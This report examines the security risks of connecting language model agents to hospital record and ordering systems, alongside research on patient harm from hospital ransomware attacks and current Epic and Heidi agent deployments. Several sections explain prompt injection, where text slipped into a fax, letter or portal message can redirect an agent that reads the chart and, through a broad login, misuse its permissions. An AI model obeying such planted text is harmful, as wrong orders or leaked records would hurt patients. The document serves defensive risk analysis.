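# Language Model Agents in Hospitals and the Clinical Attack Surface

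## Hospital records, clinical orders and language model agents

Hospitals keep patient records in software that clinicians also use to order drugs, tests and procedures. Some hospitals now connect this software to language model agents, which are programs built around a large language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text). These agents can look things up in a patient's chart and prepare documents or orders. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something into it, take something out of it, or make it stop. In a hospital, those points include fax machines and patients' messages to nurses, which few people associate with computer security, and an agent changes what can happen through each of them.

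### What a record holds and who writes to it

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds patients' charts and that clinicians use to enter orders. A US government introduction, *Electronic Health Records*, lists diagnoses, allergies, medications, vital signs, laboratory results, radiology images, progress notes and billing data among an EHR's contents. "Electronic medical record" usually means the file of a single practice. According to the newer government page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, an EHR covers the patient across different places of care and builds up over time.

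Many people write to a patient's hospital record. Doctors, nurses and therapists type notes and measurements. Laboratories send results, and specialists, pharmacies, imaging centres, emergency departments and even school clinics share what they have. Patients also write to the record, many of them through a patient portal, a website or app where they can see their own record and message their clinicians. Brown University's *Electronic Health Record Data* also lists symptoms that patients report themselves, blood sugar readings they upload and data from wearable devices. Some information still arrives on paper, such as a letter faxed by another hospital or a folder of old results brought by a patient, and a clerk scans the pages into the chart.

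Some of this material is in coded fields that ordinary software can check automatically, such as an allergy that a nurse picked from a list or a blood potassium level. Much of the rest is free text or images of pages, and for most of the EHR's history only people could make sense of it. A penicillin allergy recorded only in a scanned letter will usually not trigger an allergy warning. A language model can read the letter, which is a large part of its appeal in a hospital, but this is also why it starts to matter for security who wrote the letter.

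### One drug order, from entry to bedside

An order is an instruction entered in the EHR to give a drug, run a test or carry out a procedure. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, divides the process of giving a drug into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Electronic entry removes most of the transcribing because a legible order goes straight to the pharmacy.

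Suppose a doctor wants to give gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, to a man with a serious infection. The doctor opens his chart, picks the drug from a list and enters the dose, route (here, into a vein) and frequency. The software typically suggests values for all three. It then checks the order against the chart for a recorded allergy to the drug, interactions with his other drugs and an excessive dose. Some systems also check his laboratory results and warn the doctor if his creatinine is raised, which is a sign of poor kidney function. The most elaborate ones catch omissions too, such as a missing order for clot prevention after a joint replacement.

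The doctor can often dismiss a warning and carry on. Clinicians who see many irrelevant warnings begin to ignore the critical ones too, which safety researchers call alert fatigue. PSNet adds that clinicians can easily bypass the safety steps. The order takes effect once the doctor signs it. Approval of an order or a note is called the sign-off.

The signed order goes to the pharmacy. Under the 2015 guidance for hospital inspectors from CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, the pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose, frequency and route are appropriate, whether the drug might interact with other drugs, food, laboratory tests or the patient's diseases, and whether allergies or other conditions rule it out. Inspectors ask for evidence that pharmacists routinely do this before the first dose. A pharmacist who doubts the gentamicin dose asks the doctor about it, and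 the hospital keeps a written note of the discussion. For some drugs, typically antibiotics and those that prevent clots, the doctor can leave the dose to the pharmacist, who sets and adjusts it from the patient's laboratory results.

Pharmacy staff prepare the infusion under a pharmacist's supervision, label it and send it to the ward. *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) lists five things the nurse there has to get right: the patient, the drug, the time, the dose and the route. The nurse scans barcodes on the man's wristband and on the bag, and the software matches both against the order. When a wristband is smudged, a scanner is broken or a drug has no readable label, nurses work around the scan and the check is lost. For the most dangerous drugs, a second nurse may repeat the check independently. The infusion then runs through a pump, which may have its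 own dose limits and in some hospitals takes its settings from the EHR.

The checks on a drug order are less independent than they look. The allergy warning, the dose calculation and most of the pharmacist's review draw on the same chart, so a wrong weight or a missing allergy can get past all of them. The bedside scan confirms that the bag matches the order, so it doesn't catch a mistake in the order itself. Catching these errors then depends on people who know the patient or notice something odd. Orders for blood tests and scans go directly to the laboratory or department that carries them out, usually without a pharmacist seeing them.

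### How an agent works

A hospital can use a language model without using an agent. In *Building effective agents*, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs the steps itself. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from a speaker at an Anthropic conference, "Agents are models using tools in a loop." A program that sends each discharge letter to a model and files the summary is a workflow. If the model is asked to prepare a patient's discharge papers and chooses which parts of the chart to open, and in what order, it is an agent.

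*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's programming agent, and the same steps work on a patient's chart. Software around the model sends it a prompt containing the goal, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Because the model only produces text, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

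A doctor might ask an agent to draft an antibiotic order for the gentamicin patient. The model first requests his allergies and current drugs, which the software fetches and adds to the prompt. The model then requests recent blood results. These show the raised creatinine, so it requests a letter from the hospital that treated him last year to check whether his kidney function was already poor. Finally, it requests a draft order at a lower dose and sends a short message to the doctor, who reads the draft and decides whether to sign it. No one specified these steps in advance. Another patient might need two steps or forty, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool requests before it returns to the user. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the software replaces earlier material with a condensed version. An allergy that the agent read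 at the start may then remain only in the condensed version, or be lost entirely.

The tools usually reach other applications, such as the EHR, through pieces of software called connectors. Many connectors follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Designers can also require the agent to wait for a person at certain points, or limit the number of steps it takes. An agent does not always need a person to start it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes triggers, which are conditions that cause an agent to begin acting. In a hospital, the trigger could be a new laboratory result or an incoming fax.

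### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

By the time the agent drafts the gentamicin order, its prompt contains the doctor's request, the hospital's standing instructions, a table of blood results and a letter from another hospital, one after another in a single text. The software adds labels that mark how much weight each part should have, with the operator's instructions above the user's. But the model processes the labels along with the rest of the text, and their effect depends on how well it has been trained to follow them.

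The reason is that a language model cuts text into small units called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can mark whatever a visitor types into a form as a value, and the engine will never run it as a command. A language model has no such separation, and every word in the prompt, whoever wrote it, feeds the same prediction.

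The security specialist Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this weakness to one in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could operate it by whistling into the handset. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to send the signals on a separate channel that callers could not reach. David C doubts that language models will get an equally complete fix. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data. These measures lower the risk but do not remove it.

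Medical text makes it even harder to separate instructions from data, because charts are full of legitimate instructions. A discharge letter asks the family doctor to repeat a blood test in a week. A specialist's note advises stopping one drug before starting another. An agent that ignored every instruction in the chart would be useless, so it has to decide which ones to follow, using only the text unless the surrounding software provides other guidance. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, causing the model to depart from its user's or operator's instructions. The attacker doesn't need an account on the hospital's systems, only a way to get the text into something the model will read.

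### What an attack can damage, and where it can start

The US rule *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2003) requires hospitals to protect three properties of electronic health information and defines each. Availability means that authorised people can access and use the information when they need it. A hospital loses availability when an emergency doctor cannot open an unconscious patient's allergy list. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the information without authority. If an intruder changes a child's recorded weight, the next dose staff calculate from it will be wrong. Confidentiality means that the information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. A hospital loses confidentiality if a patient's psychiatric notes reach an employer.

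The legal meaning of integrity is too narrow for patient safety. An agent authorized to edit the chart can enter the wrong weight for a child, who then gets the same wrong dose as if an unauthorized user had entered it. Integrity therefore has to cover whether the contents are correct, whoever changed them. The rule also refers to "processes" and, in its access provisions, to software programs, so a hospital has to decide what an agent may open, just as it does for a new member of staff.

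NIST, the US standards institute, defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For a hospital that uses agents, this mainly raises the questions of who can write to the system, what it can reach and what happens when it stops.

People without a hospital login can also get text into a patient's chart, for example by sending a fax. If only people read the chart, the worst outcome is that the text misleads a reader, who may notice that something is wrong. If an agent reads the chart, the same text can influence which tool it uses next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says more generally that every component of an agent system, including its tools, memory and external data sources, widens the attack surface.

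The hospital's permissions determine what an agent can reach. An agent that summarises one patient's chart needs access only to that chart. If it runs under a login that can open every chart in the hospital and send messages, an attacker with no access of their own can use all of those permissions through a successful prompt injection. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attack is also hard to spot in the logs, which show a trusted account doing things it has permission to do. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each user or agent only the access its task needs. This is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program because nobody knows beforehand which steps the agent will take.

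Hospitals faced downtime before they used agents. During downtime, staff cannot use the clinical systems and work from paper or backups. The cause may be a failed update or ransomware, malicious software that locks systems until someone pays. In the drug order above, a full outage removes both the automatic warnings and the barcode match, and leaves the pharmacist with no chart to review. If an agent has been preparing the orders, staff must also resume work they may not have done by hand for some time. eCFR lists a plan for operating in an emergency as required, but periodic testing of that plan as only "addressable". A hospital that judges testing unreasonable in its circumstances may instead document why and, where reasonable, adopt an equivalent measure.

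## Cyberattacks on hospitals and the patient harm that was measured

In the past decade, hospitals have used their emergency plans often enough for researchers to measure what happens to patients when clinical systems stop. Almost all of the evidence comes from ransomware, which makes systems unavailable and is obvious to staff. The main statistical studies cover attacks between 2014 and 2021, before hospitals had language model agents. They measure how much patients depend on the software that hospitals are now connecting to agents.

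### From WannaCry to the attacks of 2026

The WannaCry ransomware reached England's National Health Service (NHS) on Friday 12 May 2017. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used national hospital statistics to measure its effects over the following week. WannaCry locked 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, out of their digital systems and equipment such as MRI scanners. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption, either because they shared systems with an infected organisation or because of their own precautions. A security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped the spread the same evening, but the disruption lasted about a week. Staff kept notes on paper and reported blood results by hand, and five trusts sent ambulances elsewhere. The infected trusts admitted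 about 6% fewer patients than normal and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments. Across the NHS, hospitals cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for patients with suspected cancer. None of the affected organisations had installed a Microsoft update that the NHS's technology body had advised them to apply.

*Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, an article on security in heart surgery, recounts that ransomware disabled all the clinical and non-clinical systems of Ireland's national health service in 2021. On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware infected Scripps Health, which ran four acute hospitals in San Diego with more than 1,300 beds in total. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports that Scripps lost access to its electronic health records, imaging systems and telemedicine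 service. Clinicians worked from paper, ambulances went to other hospitals, and the disruption lasted four weeks. The attackers also compromised the records of nearly 150,000 patients.

Hospitals in a chain share software, so one intrusion can reach many towns at once. The Catholic chain Ascension had 140 hospitals in 19 states when ransomware shut down its records systems in May 2024, according to Health Data Management's *Cyberattacks are undermining patient care and their trust*.

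The attacks of 2026 hit smaller organisations. *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 5 August that AnMed, a non-profit health system in South Carolina, was still working at limited capacity. An expert told Hughes that long recoveries had become a problem across the industry. JPS Health in Texas was attacked at around the same time. Both organisations switched to downtime procedures and diverted patients, according to *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks*, an article from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. Luminis Health, which runs hospitals in Annapolis and Lanham in Maryland, was attacked at the start of September and needed about six weeks to restore all its systems (Boteler, 2026, *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*).

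In October, a cyberattack hit Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska. The hospital kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere, and staff worked on paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Diversion adds more travel time in rural areas. One study included in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones.

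### How often attacks disrupt care

The US government has no count of attacks that disrupt care. The Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department publishes a list of data breaches, but hospitals have to report an incident to the office only when it compromises patient data. An attack that locks a hospital's systems and exposes no data can put patients at risk without appearing on the list.

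The Health Management Academy, an organisation for US health systems, used news coverage and hospitals' own statements to count the attacks it could find that disrupted care. It found 65 between January 2022 and the end of September 2026, a little more than one a month, as Van Alstin reported in November 2026 in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*. Staff had to work on paper in 58 of the attacks. Hospitals postponed surgery, treatment or appointments in 28 and diverted ambulances in 26. The number of hospitals affected is far higher than 65, because 21 of the attacks hit two or more hospitals at once. The May 2024 attack alone took health records offline at roughly 140 hospitals.

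The Academy then checked its cases against the federal list. As many as one in five cyberattacks on hospitals and other providers were missing, even after it had allowed a year for organisations to investigate, and the missing ones included some of the 65 that disrupted care. Breach reports are also misleading about the recent trend in danger to patients. They rose for the third year running in 2025, to 776, while the Academy's count of disruptive attacks rose from 11 in 2022 to 21 in 2023, then fell to 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025, with eight in the first nine months of 2026.

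The Academy's own count is a minimum because it includes only disruptions that were made public. It also leaves out attacks on suppliers, such as the 2024 attack on the payments company Change Healthcare. However, ransomware does not always affect patient care. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that nearly 75% of the ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected care in some way, which leaves about a quarter with no documented effect.

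### Deaths among patients already in hospital

Cancelled operations are easy to count, but they do not prove that anyone's health suffered. Economists have long argued that American hospitals overtreat, so a week with fewer scans and procedures might do little harm. Death rates before and during an attack are also hard to compare, because a hospital that turns ambulances away treats a different mix of patients.

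In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) avoided the second problem by focusing on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so the attack had not influenced whether they were admitted or sent elsewhere.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay first built a database of ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers. They combined records from a commercial security firm with the federal breach list, then searched the news for signs of disruption. *Hacked to Pieces?*, their earlier working paper, reports 374 attacks from 2016 to 2021, of which 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked these attacks to the claims that hospitals send to Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The claims include all patients in traditional Medicare, but not those in private Medicare plans, and record when each patient arrived and left, and whether they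 left alive.

The researchers used two sets of control hospitals. The first set contained hospitals in the same state that had no attack and were outside the attacked hospital's referral region, because nearby hospitals would be receiving its diverted patients. For the published version, they narrowed this group to 873 hospitals that resembled the 148 attacked ones. The second set contained hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, and so presumably shared whatever had made the others a target. Attacked hospitals were larger than the rest and had slightly higher death rates even before the attacks, but none of the characteristics the researchers tested, including death rates and patient numbers in the previous week, predicted when an attack would come.

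Ransomware attacks cut hospitals' patient volume by 17 to 24% in the first week, and volume recovered within three weeks, according to a working paper's abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. The researchers estimated larger drops in some services, with 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance and 44% less revenue from imaging.

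The researchers estimated the effect on deaths in two steps. Among patients admitted in the five weeks before the attack, they compared those still in hospital on the day the hospital discovered it with those whose stays had ended before that day. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those whose stays have ended, so this comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. To remove that effect, the researchers then made the same comparison, for the same dates, at the control hospitals and subtracted the result, after adjusting for age, other illnesses, intensive care and similar differences.

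The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives the death rates behind the percentages in the abstract. With the matched hospitals as controls, an average of 37.4 of every 1,000 patients died in hospital, and being in an attacked hospital added 12.7 deaths per 1,000, a rise of 34%. With the later-attacked hospitals as controls, the average was 36.4 and the attack added 14.0, a rise of 38%. Either way, the rate rose from about 37 to about 50 per 1,000, or one additional death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in the hospital when the attack began.

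The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 4 to 21 additional deaths per 1,000 in the first comparison and from about 5 to 23 in the second. The percentages also make the effect look somewhat larger because they are calculated from the average death rate for everyone in the sample. Even without an attack, patients still in the hospital on the chosen day died at a rate 21 to 28 per 1,000 higher than the others, before adjustment. Relative to that higher rate, the increase is a smaller percentage, although the number of additional deaths per 1,000 is the same.

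The result holds up fairly well when the method changes. Adjusting for patients' characteristics barely changes it. Leaving out the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, lowers the estimates to 11.5 and 12.6 per 1,000, and the 11.5 estimate is only weakly significant. The choice of control hospitals matters more. The working paper used all unattacked hospitals in the state but outside the region, without matching, and found a rise of 7.7 per 1,000, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

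The same working paper found no comparable rise in deaths within 30 days. This may be because some patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home. But the 30-day estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the one in hospital deaths.

If the disruption itself causes the deaths, worse disruption should cause more of them, and the working paper's results are consistent with this. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths rose by 12.8 to 18.7 per 1,000 patients. Among Black patients, the rise across all the attacks was about 22 per 1,000, which the researchers connect with other evidence that these patients fare worse when hospitals are under strain. The rise was smaller, at 4 to 5 per 1,000, among patients who came in during the first week of an attack, but this figure is harder to interpret because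 hospitals had by then begun to choose which patients to accept.

Straw and colleagues report that the published estimate for the whole period is 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month. The estimate excludes younger patients, most people with other insurance, and everyone whose care suffered at another hospital.

Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths during WannaCry, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments, which averaged 0.3 per trust per day. Their margin of error for the infected trusts was 0.1 deaths a day in either direction, so a rise of about a third, the size that Neprash and colleagues found among inpatients, could have gone undetected. Ghafur and colleagues also call mortality a crude measure of harm. WannaCry stopped spreading within a day, whereas many later attacks kept systems down for weeks.

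A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found the opposite association, with a higher 2017 mortality index at NHS hospitals affected by WannaCry. This is weak evidence that the attack caused harm, because a week of disruption is unlikely to change a full-year figure much, and hospitals that had neglected their computers may have had other problems.

### At the hospitals next door

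Patients who cannot go to an attacked hospital go elsewhere. Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego that belonged to a different organisation and had working computers while Scripps was down. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after, a total of 19,857 visits.

| Measure at the two departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
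|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Median emergency stay of admitted patients | 10 hours 14 minutes | 13 hours 42 minutes |
| Suspected-stroke alerts ("stroke codes") | 59 | 103 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Stroke patients waited no longer for a brain scan than before, and those who received clot-dissolving drugs got them about as fast, although the groups are too small for a proper test. But more than twice as many people in the queue left before a doctor or nurse practitioner had seen them, and what happened to them afterwards is unknown. Across the county, the median time that hospitals spent turning ambulances away, added up over all the hospitals, rose from 27 to 47 hours a day.

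The study has no control group, and April and May 2021 may have differed for other reasons, such as infections or the season. But larger samples support its main finding, that patients move to other hospitals. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, examined attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. The news summary *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* reports that they identified eight attacks, which disrupted 15 hospitals, and compared these hospitals with 355 that were not attacked. Before the attacks, the affected hospitals averaged about 741 emergency visits and 182 admissions a week. Both figures fell during the attacks and rose at nearby hospitals that were not attacked. The working paper by McGlave and colleagues found the same pattern nationally. Emergency visits across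 the wider region did not fall, so nearby hospitals must have absorbed nearly all the displaced patients. About 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years that paper covered, but one in four hospital markets were affected.

Two studies disagree on whether patients' move to nearby hospitals harms them. Pham and colleagues (2024) followed people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who went to hospitals near an attacked one. Straw and colleagues report that, in that study, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. The numbers of patients must be small. The smallest group that can produce 4.5% is 22 patients with one good outcome. In a group of that size, a few patients with a different age, cause of arrest or delay before chest compressions could account for much of the change.

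McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, either among patients already there or among those who came in during the first week. The published appendix repeats the test for patients already there and estimates a rise of 1.3 deaths per 1,000 across the referral region and 0.3 per 1,000 at the nearest neighbours, compared with an average of 40 per 1,000. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

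Both results can be true, because the two studies looked at different patients. Those already admitted to a neighbouring hospital had a bed, a chart and working systems, so crowding in the emergency department affected them only indirectly. Cardiac arrest patients depend on how far the ambulance has to drive and whether a team is free when they arrive. They are also so few that even a large rise in their deaths would barely change a hospital's overall mortality. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 admissions followed a cardiac arrest, and that the entire drop in good outcomes in Pham's figures was due to additional deaths. Overall mortality would then rise by fewer than 2 per 1,000, which the Medicare study could easily miss.

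The Medicare study also averages over dozens of attacks, many of which caused little disruption, whereas Pham and colleagues studied hospitals near a severe one. Its estimate for the nearest neighbouring hospitals is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 9 per 1,000. Overall, there is evidence against a large general rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but there could still be a serious danger to the small number of patients for whom a delay of minutes matters. Pham's study is a reason to measure that danger in more places.

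### Synnovis and other traced cases

Statistics of this kind can't show which patients would otherwise have lived. Some hospitals have reviewed individual cases instead, and the best-known example comes from London. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals there. The attackers were probably Qilin, a Russian group, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Cyberattacks on health care organizations rise after Change Healthcare incident*.

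Losing one supplier's laboratory systems was enough to stop operations. Before a transfusion, a laboratory normally checks that the donated blood is compatible with the patient's, and surgeons need matched blood in reserve before they start many operations. The hospitals could no longer match blood reliably, so they delayed surgery and fell back on type O, which most patients can receive. That used up the stock of O blood, and the health service had to appeal for more donors. Straw and colleagues describe the result as a national blood shortage that delayed life-saving operations.

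A later review of patients' cases linked 170 incidents of harm to the attack, from causes such as cancelled transfusions and operations, and confirmed one death, in which a delayed blood test result was a contributing factor. "Contributing" is more accurate than "caused" because a very ill patient usually has several things going wrong at once, and reviewers can only judge whether an earlier result would have led doctors to act differently. Reviews like this one can find harm that falls well short of death, which the Medicare study could not, but they miss cases that nobody thought to connect with the attack.

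It is less clear how much harm the attacks caused in other cases. In the United States, a lawsuit over a baby's death during a ransomware attack was settled, so no court decided whether the attack was to blame. In Ireland, doctors described five cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted during the 2021 attack. Radiotherapy is given in many small doses on a strict timetable, and a gap gives the tumour time to regrow. The doctors could show that the interruption put these patients at risk, but with only five cases they could not show how many did worse because of it. Elsewhere, clinicians who lost their chemotherapy software reconstructed doses from memory.

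Breaches of confidentiality can also harm patients, even when every system keeps running. The hacker who stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. At Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, attackers published clinical photographs of undressed breast cancer patients. A count of hospitals working on paper would include neither attack.

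### Harm that nobody could count

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. Forty of the studies are qualitative accounts, often by clinicians who lived through the attack, so the review can list kinds of harm but cannot estimate how common each one is. Frequency is hard to estimate partly because hospitals usually report safety incidents through the same computers that the attack has disabled. Some staff also said online that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared for their jobs.

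Reviewers searched health forums on Reddit and found 184 posts that described harm, compared with 132 harms in the academic studies. The posts include details missing from the journals, such as broken door controls and pagers that left nurses unable to reach a doctor for a dying patient. A clinician checked that each post was relevant, but nobody could check the posts against hospital records, so they are better used as leads than as a count of harms.

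A more basic limitation, which matters most for agents, is that all the studies start from an attack that somebody noticed. Neprash and colleagues date an attack from its discovery, typically the day when the hospital finds encrypted files and a ransom demand. If an intruder changed the weights or allergies in a set of charts and left everything running, there would be no such day. The hospital would appear in the database as not attacked, and could even serve as a control.

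The same would be true if an intruder quietly altered records for some weeks before locking the systems. Any deaths from the altered records would fall in the period before discovery, which the researchers treat as normal, so the attack would look less deadly than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened in the attacks they studied, but their method could not have detected it.

Medicare claims would not reveal harm from altered records either. A claim lists a patient's diagnoses, the services billed and whether the patient left the hospital alive, but not the dose a nurse gave or the chart entry on which a doctor based it. If a frail woman died because somebody changed her kidney results, her claims would look the same as if she had died of her illness.

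Ransomware attacks give indirect evidence of how wrong information affects care. In one of the reviewed studies, laboratory staff found more specimens with wrong names and case numbers during the outage. In another, ward staff were unlikely to discover allergies that had been missed at admission. But staff in those hospitals knew the information was unreliable, and many were checking it for that reason. When the screens work normally, doctors and pharmacists have no such reason to doubt the chart.

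The 34 to 38% rise therefore measures the effect when a hospital suddenly loses its systems and its staff know it. It does not apply to an agent that enters a wrong dose in a working system, where the harm might affect one patient or continue for months. To find such errors, researchers would have to compare charts with something outside them, such as paper originals, the pharmacy's stock or the patients themselves, and none of these studies did.

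## What agents can read, draft and do in hospitals now

Whether an agent could enter a wrong dose in a live system depends on how much authority the hospital gives it. Some agents only read and summarise charts. Others draft notes, messages or orders that a clinician must sign off, and a few may act without a person approving each step.

If everything an agent produces needs a signature, the agent has authority only to draft, even though vendors often call such agents "autonomous" for choosing their own steps.

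### Agents that read and summarise

Epic, the largest EHR vendor, holds 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market. At its annual meeting in August 2026, the company reported that more than 300 healthcare organisations use its AI summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians, summarises a patient's chart before a visit, including notes from other organisations received through Epic's record-sharing service. In a survey of Epic's users, 68% said that summaries with these outside notes had shown them information they would otherwise have missed.

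An agent's summary can help a doctor by including an outside note the doctor would never have found. This also creates a security risk, because the doctor is unlikely to open the note to check whether the summary is right.

Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, talks with a patient through the portal before the visit, and Art and Emmie then use the conversation to list topics for the doctor. In August this was live at Ochsner Health and with five other physicians.

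Some hospitals have built agents for particular jobs. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (July 2026) describes chart summaries that case managers use in discharge rounds at all nine of ECU Health's hospitals. ECU estimates that the summaries save about 20 hours of chart review a week. Advocate Health uses autonomous agents to prepare charts for inpatient pharmacy and for infusions (drugs given by drip).

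Preparing a chart normally means gathering the history, allergies and results that a pharmacist or nurse needs before starting work. Epic's announcement does not mention agents approving or changing orders, but an agent that leaves out a raised creatinine result could weaken the pharmacist's review without changing the order. The pharmacist can guard against this by opening the original results, though this uses some of the time the agent saved.

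### Agents that draft for sign-off

Chart with Art, another Epic product, listens to the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts the note. Fierce Healthcare wrote that it also "tees up other documentation for the clinician to review", a description that does not mention orders. By August clinicians were using Chart with Art in more than 70 specialties. Houston Methodist began using a version for bedside nurses in March, and 11 health systems now have it.

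Companies that began by selling scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a note, are also moving to agents. Heidi, one of these vendors, launched agents on 2 October 2026. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes how a clinician gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent then makes a plan, works through the practice's software and presents finished drafts for sign-off. It can prepare the charts for a whole day's clinic or search a doctor's entire patient list for overdue tests, and clinicians can save these jobs as scheduled routines. The agent reads from the EHR, the calendar, the patient portal and email inboxes, and drafts messages.

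Heidi's agent has wide access but little authority. It may read a stranger's email and a patient's chart in the same job, but a clinician is supposed to approve its output.

The protection from approval depends on how carefully clinicians read the drafts, and there will be many. Heidi reports that its software has identified more than 400 million follow-up tasks from more than 175 million visits, or over two per visit. If agents turn most of these into drafts, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day could have more than 50 extra items to approve. Alert fatigue, which makes clinicians pay less attention to frequent warnings, could then affect how they read drafts, especially if the drafts are nearly always right.

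### Hospital-built agents and outside connections

Agent Factory is Epic's platform for building, running and monitoring agents. A hospital can use or adapt one of about 120 existing AI features, or make a new agent without writing code. Early adopters, including Advocate and ECU, were using the platform in summer 2026, and Epic plans to release it widely in 2027. Hospitals will then have agents designed by their own staff, and each will need its own permissions.

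Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that agents built in Epic will also be able to connect to other companies' software through MCP, the shared standard for connectors. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's online catalogue from March 2027. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other companies, said in November that the company would build incoming connections at the same time, so that outside agents could work with the EHR. She gave no release month and did not specify which functions outside agents could use.

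The functions a connection offers matter more than the standard it uses. An incoming connection that accepts draft orders adds far more to the attack surface than one that only returns a list of appointments. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the same conference panel, pointed out that MCP gives an agent only the functions that the EHR already makes available to other software. Developers who need more sometimes let their software operate the EHR's screens as a person would. A hospital that limits its official connections could still have an agent clicking through the EHR under a clinician's login, with all of that clinician's permissions.

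Epic's executives said that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information. This leaves hospitals to judge whether each connection is safe, including whether an attacker has compromised the connector's supplier.

### Ordering without sign-off

None of the hospital deployments described above is publicly reported to order drugs or tests without a clinician's sign-off. Hospital leaders seem to prefer that limit. In a November 2025 survey released by the company Carta Healthcare, they considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical settings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*. Epic may eventually test their caution, since Diaz (2026) reported in October that the company was looking at agents for routine visits (*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

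The US state of Utah lets some companies' AI prescribe without prior sign-off, outside hospitals and within narrow limits. The state's AI office can agree with a company to relax a particular rule for up to 12 months at a time if the regulator responsible for that rule also signs. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three companies whose AI may refill existing prescriptions: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI. Two more companies' AI may assess patients and start treatment. Nolla Health treats mild acne with creams and gels, and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy exercises, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes as care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

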